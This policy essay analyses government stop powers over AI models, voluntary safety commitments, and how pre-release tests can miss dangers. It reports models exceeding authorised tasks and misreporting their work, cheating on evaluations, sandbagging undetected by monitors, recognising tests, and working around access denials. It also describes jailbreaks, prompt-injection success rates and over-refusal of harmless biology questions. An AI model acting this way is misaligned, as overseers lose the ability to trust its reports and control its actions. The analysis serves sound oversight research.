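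The models came back in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and on June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards before the model returned. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide suspension. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

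The fix made the product somewhat worse because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends them to an older, weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about this and about refusals of basic biology questions. These false alarms partly support Mowshowitz's doubts about filtering coding requests.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, but no statute required his approval. Here the use of a stop power led to more government review before release, although supporters of such powers often present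 them as an alternative to government review.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison was fair, the Amazon finding would score low on the first point. Officials could use such a score to decide when to intervene, provided that developers did not have final authority over it.

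### The legal authority

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department normally uses to control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military applications. Regulations under the act let the department send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

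Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16. The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that could serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of that rule odd, since the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and named no military use.

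The government's case is weakest on whether using a model counts as exporting it. A foreign customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar challenge, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even with a strong legal argument, a company given 90 minutes to comply has to obey the order before it can challenge it in court.

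### Three designs for a stop power

Congress could replace this improvised authority with a stop power written for AI models. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Anthropic was pitching a third design to lawmakers by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
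|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Homeland Security Secretary |
| What they must find | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | That a covered incident has already happened |
| How long the order lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not reported | No stated limit |
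| When a court is involved | After a final order | Before the model stops | After the order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that a model's development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before that, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would remove the risk. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and each renewal would require a new finding.

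This would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June, but not prompt judicial review. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order can last 45 days, so a suspension as long as Fable 5's could end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it. Once an order is final, the federal district court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

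The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is valuable, but it applies only when that risk is the reason for the restriction. An official who cited foreign military intelligence instead, as Lutnick did, could argue that the limit does not apply. Adding a reference to export controls would make the bill harder to evade.

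Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge before a model had to stop, and would bar every other agency from suspending the model's development, release or internal use. This would make it much harder to suspend a model as part of a political vendetta. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but a judge with no background in AI would have to assess disputed test results very quickly and might reasonably hesitate. The draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. It is limited to risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspensions difficult, though what happened in June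 is also a fair argument for doing so.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to keep the technical ability to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering or shut it down completely. Regulators would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. A provider would have 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a stop order. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days.

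The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government use this power only after an incident has occurred, such as unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. A model that resists shutdown or pursues an unintended goal would also qualify, even without any deaths. But a researcher's discovery of a jailbreak would not, so the act would probably not have covered Fable 5. The act also excludes events during structured testing, so it is doubtful whether it would cover a case like the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, its sponsor, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January.

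### Where stopping comes too late

Some harms would be over before any of these procedures began. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that recognised an incident on Monday could lawfully report it on Thursday, and the Secretary would then need time to decide. An AI agent might finish an attack on computer networks in an afternoon. The developer can usually act sooner than the government, so the Kill Switch Act's requirement to maintain a working shutdown mechanism may prevent more harm than the power it gives the government to order a shutdown.

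A model also becomes harder to stop as more people depend on it. Switching off a model that thousands of hospitals use could injure patients, so officials might hesitate even when the model was dangerous. The Kill Switch Act requires regulators to consider backup systems, which would help only if customers had tested them. A model is easiest to stop during a limited preview, when few people rely on it, but there is also less use to learn from.

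Monitoring and stop powers are hardest to apply to models whose weights have been published. A FRONTIER Act order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, not strangers who had downloaded the weights. The developer couldn't monitor those strangers either, because copies on other people's computers send no data back to it. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it wouldn't cover a developer that only published weights.

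Supporters of this position therefore need an exception for published weights, with some evaluation before the developer gives up control. The developer could first offer the model through an interface for several months, while monitors can still see how people use it and a stop order would still work. This would miss some problems, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which most customers of a hosted service cannot do.

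## Whether incentives can do the work of a mandate

The earlier insurance example covered one developer on its own. A developer with a close rival could also lose customers while it tests, so a reward that looks generous can be far too small.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each expects a profit of $100 million. A thorough evaluation costs $10 million. If only one developer tests its model, its rival releases first and takes $30 million of business from it. Each untested model also costs each developer an expected $25 million, because an accident with either model would put customers off AI products in general. The table gives each developer's profit in millions of dollars, based on these invented numbers.

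| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 90, B 90 | A 35, B 105 |
| **A skips** | A 105, B 35 | A 50, B 50 |

If B tests, A earns $105 million by skipping and $90 million by testing. If B skips, A earns $50 million by skipping and $35 million by testing. A is $15 million better off skipping either way, and so is B, so both skip. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they earn $50 million each when they would have earned $90 million each if both had tested.

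A reward of more than $15 million per developer would change the outcome. In general, the reward has to exceed *C* + *S* − *L*, where *C* is the cost of the test, *S* is the business a developer loses by testing when its rival doesn't, and *L* is the loss a developer expects from releasing its own model untested.

The size of *S* matters most. If releasing first would win $200 million of business instead of $30 million, the reward would have to exceed $185 million, and nobody is likely to pay that for a $10 million test. But a rule that bound both developers would cost each of them only $10 million, since neither could skip the test to release first. Both would gain from such a rule, so a developer could sincerely lobby for it and still skip the test until the rule passed.

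Developers would not always welcome the mandate. If an untested release cost each of them only $3 million, each would earn $94 million by skipping the tests and $90 million by running them. They would then oppose the mandate even if an accident could do billions of dollars of damage to everyone else.

The developers could also solve this problem without a reward or a law. A could promise to test if B does. B would then be choosing between $90 million and $50 million, so it would test. This works only if each developer can see whether the other tested, and it gets harder with every additional developer that has to agree.

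### The record of voluntary promises

The White House collected the first large set of promises in 2023, when AI companies agreed to eight commitments, including ones on outside testing, information sharing and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 signatories had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, often because the commitments were vague, and resolved these differences with the rest of the team.

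The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their testers had covered every risk area listed in the commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done that anyway to sell the models.

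A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof, so it may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models. The scores also don't establish whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because the best performers might have done the same without them.

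The next round of promises was easier to check. Tech Monitor reported that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a dozen companies committed to publish safety frameworks and to stop work on any model whose risks they could not mitigate. When the deadline came in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Four more companies joined later. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counts 12 companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

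Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on safety and gave none higher than a C+. Its reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that all four had weakened or dropped their red lines, the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. The grades are more debatable, because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and four companies did not answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. One of the four, Mistral, said that the grading did not suit its approach to developing models.

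Developers sometimes finish evaluations late, too. Anthropic admitted in October 2024, in the public log of its safety policy, that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its own deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work. It may well be right, but it was relaxing a requirement that it had set itself and failed to meet.

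### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's cancelled release

In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this pledge on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that this made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the game's terms, Anthropic was unwilling to take $35 million while its rival took $105 million.

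Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that a footnote in the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's retreat from the pledge but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without copying the new risk reports.

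The pledge's replacement resembles the conditional promise in the game. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delaying a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet done the same. Anthropic will also delay if it is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong case that its own model is safe. The first commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors fails to contain the risk, and the policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

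A company can still do more than it has promised. In April, Anthropic added a line saying it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed the training of its next model.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for voluntary testing. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and had sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't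 quite meet the bar" for staying in scope.

No law required OpenAI to run those tests or to act on them, and the cancellation came just before its annual developer conference. But customers would also have noticed this fault. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's interest. The two could easily conflict if a model pleased almost every customer but helped one of them make a pathogen.

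OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after a series of incidents in which its agents had got into other organisations' systems. Soon after the cancellation, in November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, rating both "critical" for cyber risk and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It also widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI itself chose the standard it applied in September and judged the new models fit to release in November.

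### Chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry ran a much longer experiment with voluntary rules. In 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no limits on pollution, members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes.

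In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that plants had to file with the federal government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level its size and line of business would predict.

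The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and they then improved more slowly than those that stayed out. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. They suggest that membership could work as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike from outside.

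*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection among the main problems of self-regulation, meaning that poor performers may join to improve their reputations. The same could happen with schemes such as the White House accord. xAI signed the accord in September 2026, less than three months after the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F. It may have wanted to improve or to shield itself from criticism.

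The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI developers, though. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers rather than 1,500 companies, so a developer can less easily shirk unnoticed, and each has more to lose from an accident that damages the industry's reputation. But King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' claims only because a law made plants report their emissions, and no comparable public data exist on how thoroughly developers test their models.

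Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care because operators did not just grade themselves. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. So even this voluntary scheme was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Most operators were also local monopolies at the time, so a plant that stopped for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. In the game's terms, *S* was close to zero, which is very different from the position of AI developers.

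According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes tend to have an outside threat to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. By 2002 Responsible Care had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The White House accord already provides for auditors and regular meetings. The outside threat comes mostly from the bills in Congress, so the accord may weaken if they fail.

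### Incentives and mandates compared

Mandates are most useful with reluctant companies, because a reward works only on a developer that values it, whereas a mandate applies regardless. The six Seoul signatories without frameworks evidently did not value a good reputation enough to write them. Neither incentives nor mandates have more than a little reach over foreign developers that publish their weights.

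Neither a mandate nor an incentive guarantees a good test. A law can require a developer to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, but a developer that wants a low score can get one by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The weak tests that Anthropic admitted to in 2024 would probably have satisfied a simple duty to test. A reward for passing makes this worse, because it encourages the developer to find nothing. It is better to reward the discovery of problems, as companies do when they pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw they report. Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 companies had no public evidence of doing this for AI, even though they had promised to.

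How candid a developer is depends a lot on the consequences of an honest answer. Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from declaring a model dangerous, and a law that blocked dangerous models would discourage it more strongly. A law can punish lying, but it is hard to prove that a developer lied about an ambiguous result. Voluntary schemes discourage candour less because admitting a problem has milder consequences. Anthropic might not have volunteered its 2024 lapses if each had carried a fine. But a developer in a voluntary scheme can also keep quiet without penalty, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a developer with nothing to admit.

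Voluntary rules are much faster to change than laws. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing months after its introduction. One version strengthened the policy by giving the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But the company dropped its pledge just as easily. A statute would have made it harder to drop the pledge, but also harder to fix a bad threshold.

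The two developers in the game would need more than $30 million in combined rewards for each round of releases, or more than $120 million a year if each released four models. A penalty of more than $15 million for skipping evaluation would have the same effect on their choices, and nobody would have to pay it if it worked. But the mandate would need inspectors, and it would force developers to test harmless models unless its threshold excluded them. Rewards can also waste money on harmless models, because developers will most readily volunteer those.

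Incentives look adequate for faults that annoy customers and for companies that already want to test. They look much weaker where a developer has a rival close behind it and the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers.

### A mandatory minimum with rewards above it

Mandates and incentives can also work together. Suppose the law makes both developers run the $10 million test, so neither can gain by skipping it. A further evaluation, which wouldn't delay release, would cost each developer $4 million and save it $1 million in expected losses. A reward of just over $3 million would then be enough to persuade each developer to run it. Much of the original reward compensated developers for the risk of losing business to a rival, and the law has removed that risk.

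California already has something like this combination of mandate and incentive. SB 53 sets the minimum and SB 813 adds voluntary audits above it, though the reward for an audit is uncertain without a safe harbour. A combination can also go wrong if developers treat the minimum as all that can be expected of them.

Another option is a voluntary scheme that becomes a legal duty if it fails. Congress could, for example, make outside audits compulsory if any signatory of the White House accord has not published an audit by a certain date. The careful companies would then have a reason to press the others to publish. One company's refusal would subject all of them to the law, which is a little unfair, but the careful companies could easily comply.

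A duty to disclose might also make voluntary promises more credible. Anthropic's conditional commitments depend on evidence about its competitors' safeguards, which currently comes largely from what they choose to reveal. If every developer had to report which tests it ran, how long they took and what they found, Anthropic could tell much more easily whether its conditions applied. Its competitors could safely make similar promises in return.

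### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A few more decisions like OpenAI's would strengthen the case for incentives, especially if the danger was one that customers would never notice and a rival was only weeks behind. Audits under the White House accord could also strengthen it, if they contained real criticism and the companies acted on it. If a developer found a grave danger to outsiders and released the model anyway, that would count heavily against relying on incentives, but such a case might never become public without a leak or a duty to report.

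In a more systematic test, independent evaluators would repeat a random sample of developers' dangerous-capability tests, with better elicitation, and count the capabilities the developers had missed. If developers missed no more when testing voluntarily than when the law required it, a mandate would add little except to extend testing to developers who wouldn't volunteer.

A fair comparison would be hard to find because developers usually sell the same model in places with and without a mandate. Researchers could instead compare testing before and after a law takes effect, such as Illinois's audit requirement in 2028. They would have to account for models becoming more capable in the meantime, which would probably lead developers to test more even without a law. King and Lenox had three years of emissions data from before Responsible Care began. A similar baseline for AI would require developers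 to start reporting their testing in a standard form well before any duty to test took effect.

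## What tests can show before a model is in use

Mandates and incentives both rely on testers to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may still succeed when someone else gives it better instructions, different tools or more time.

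### Showing that a model cannot do something

Release decisions often depend on the harder claim, that a model cannot do something. A developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards has to argue that it could not help much with a serious attack, whoever uses it. Testers can support that argument only if they have tried thoroughly to draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. They may turn off the model's refusals, let it reason for longer, connect it to specialist software, retrain it on similar tasks or give it many attempts.

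Small changes to a test's set-up can greatly change a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled, with the same weights, when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI had published its safety report on the model 20 days earlier. OpenAI wanted a high score on this test and still missed most of what the model could do. A developer could easily miss as much in a weapons test, where a low score helps it release the model.

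The number of attempts also affects what a test can show. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated break-in in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 20%, it had about an 11% chance of failing all ten, and a tester might then have reported that it lacked the skill. For a model with a 5% success rate, the chance of failing all ten is about 60%.

It is just as hard to show that no user can get past a model's safeguards. According to The Decoder, UK AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, summarised by MLex (2025), found that testers could still break the safeguards of every model they had tried, although it took them 40 times longer than two years before. Testers can measure how much work it takes to break safeguards, but they cannot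 certify that safeguards are unbreakable. The measurement is still useful, because safeguards that take experts weeks to break would probably stop most amateurs.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails at a rate *p*, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence level, they need about 3 million trials without a failure.

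The table compares this with the 10 million jobs a day from the earlier invented example. The middle row uses the size of OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra and assumes an imaginary fault that never appeared in that simulation.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | about 550 |
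| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on the harm a failure would cause. One failure in 18,000 may be acceptable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if the model deletes a hospital's records.

A developer might afford 3 million short chat replies, but 3 million coding jobs that each last several hours would cost far more. Testers also have to find the failures, and since no staff could read 3 million transcripts, they use other AI models to check them. If the checker catches only half the failures, the upper bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

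The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the model will face in use, but test prompts are not. Testers make many of them difficult on purpose, which overstates the failure rate, and leave out situations they did not think of, which understates it. Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, illustrate the problem. In one, a second AI system had just refused Astra permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In the other, Astra met an obstacle in the computer environment, such as a message denying access, and looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. A tester who had run only the first test might have concluded that Astra respects restrictions. OpenAI revised the report six days after publishing it to stress that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

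A developer can get closer to a random sample by replaying real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the final reply in each, and used automated labels to count the replies that broke its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would violate the harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also ran the replay with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with what had really happened. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2.

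That is impressive accuracy for everyday faults. But the sample leaves out conversations with images, as well as users who do not share their data. It is also drawn from what people asked an older model, so it would miss a criminal who starts using the new one because it is better at hacking.

This kind of statistics doesn't suit attackers, because they can choose their prompts and keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The security company Gray Swan therefore reports results for repeated attacks. It tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could make a model do something harmful, such as leak data. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so an attacker who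 designed new ones for Astra might do better.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A law that relies on a test score also has to specify how testers calculate it. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a coding task could be, in human working time, for GPT-5.6 Sol to complete it in half its attempts. The test has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts to cheat.

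| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a law required government review of any model that could complete 50-hour tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the usual scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, and covered under the other two. All three scoring rules have faults. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, so a developer could benefit from leaving its model prone to cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with coding skill it did not show, though finding the loophole is also a skill. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

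The law should probably have testers report all three results rather than name one rule and accept its faults. If only some of the results cross the threshold, the model would be examined more closely. Some harmless models would be examined too, but that is a much smaller burden than a ban.

METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other test results, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. This method is reasonable, but its conclusion would be harder to defend in court than a measurement. The other test results also came from OpenAI, which had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

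UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model checked for cheating had attempted it in AISI's cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%, but METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The rate therefore seems to depend a lot on the test. Testers cannot rely on asking the model, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

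When a model passes a test, evaluators need to check that it didn't cheat before they conclude that it has the ability being tested. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results they publish, and CAISI has built a tool that searches its old transcripts for cheating. The work is slow, and UK AISI warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may leave too little time for it.

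### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A score can also depend on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one set of software and 99.9% with another.

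The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every developer's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other version uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", well above its best score with the standard software. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

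If a law set a threshold at 80%, whether it covered Astra would depend on which software the testers used. The right choice depends on the purpose of the test. To rank models, testers should use the same software for all of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard software. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

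A threshold for danger should use the best result that a capable user could get, since an attacker has no reason to use the standard software. ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle-solving, not dangerous abilities, but a long cyberattack also requires a model to remember what it has tried, so better software would probably raise scores on cyberattack tests too. A developer could then bring a released model over the threshold by improving the software, without changing the model's weights. A definition of substantial modification that considered only retraining would not cover this.

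### Models that recognise tests

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. Testers look for this recognition mainly in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that in 16% of samples GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that its conduct was being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. UK AISI found lower rates for Sol, 3.2% and 9%, in two evaluations of whether it would sabotage safety research.

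Apollo's lower figure for the newer model, Sol, may mean that it recognises tests less often, or just that it mentions them less often. Recognising a test also doesn't always help a model pass it. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

If a model's output states in 9% of trials that it recognises the test, testers can exclude those trials and keep 91% of their sample. They cannot correct for recognition that the output never mentions. In that case, the 3/*n* calculation gives a bound only for the model's behaviour in tests, and its behaviour in use could be worse.

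A model could also hide a skill by doing badly on purpose. Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions incorrectly, and Sol's accuracy did not drop, which is mildly reassuring. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations, Astra could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill, because monitoring, the usual check, might not reveal the deception. The result doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

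METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. It might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Telling a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says traditional testing before release does not provide.

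### Faults found and fixed

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and point out that a test can be worth running without proving a model safe. If testers find a serious hole in a model's safeguards, the developer can close it, even if the testers missed others.

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards OpenAI was preparing against biological misuse, and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the testers had access to unfinished prototypes. When they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. They filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to repair its products, change how it enforced its rules and retrain some of its filters. By the end, attackers needed sophisticated methods and set off many alarms while developing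 them.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its filters to test. The testers found two weaknesses, which Anthropic patched, and a universal jailbreak that exposed a deeper problem. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by redesigning the structure of its safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A redesign would have been much harder to do in a hurry after an attack.

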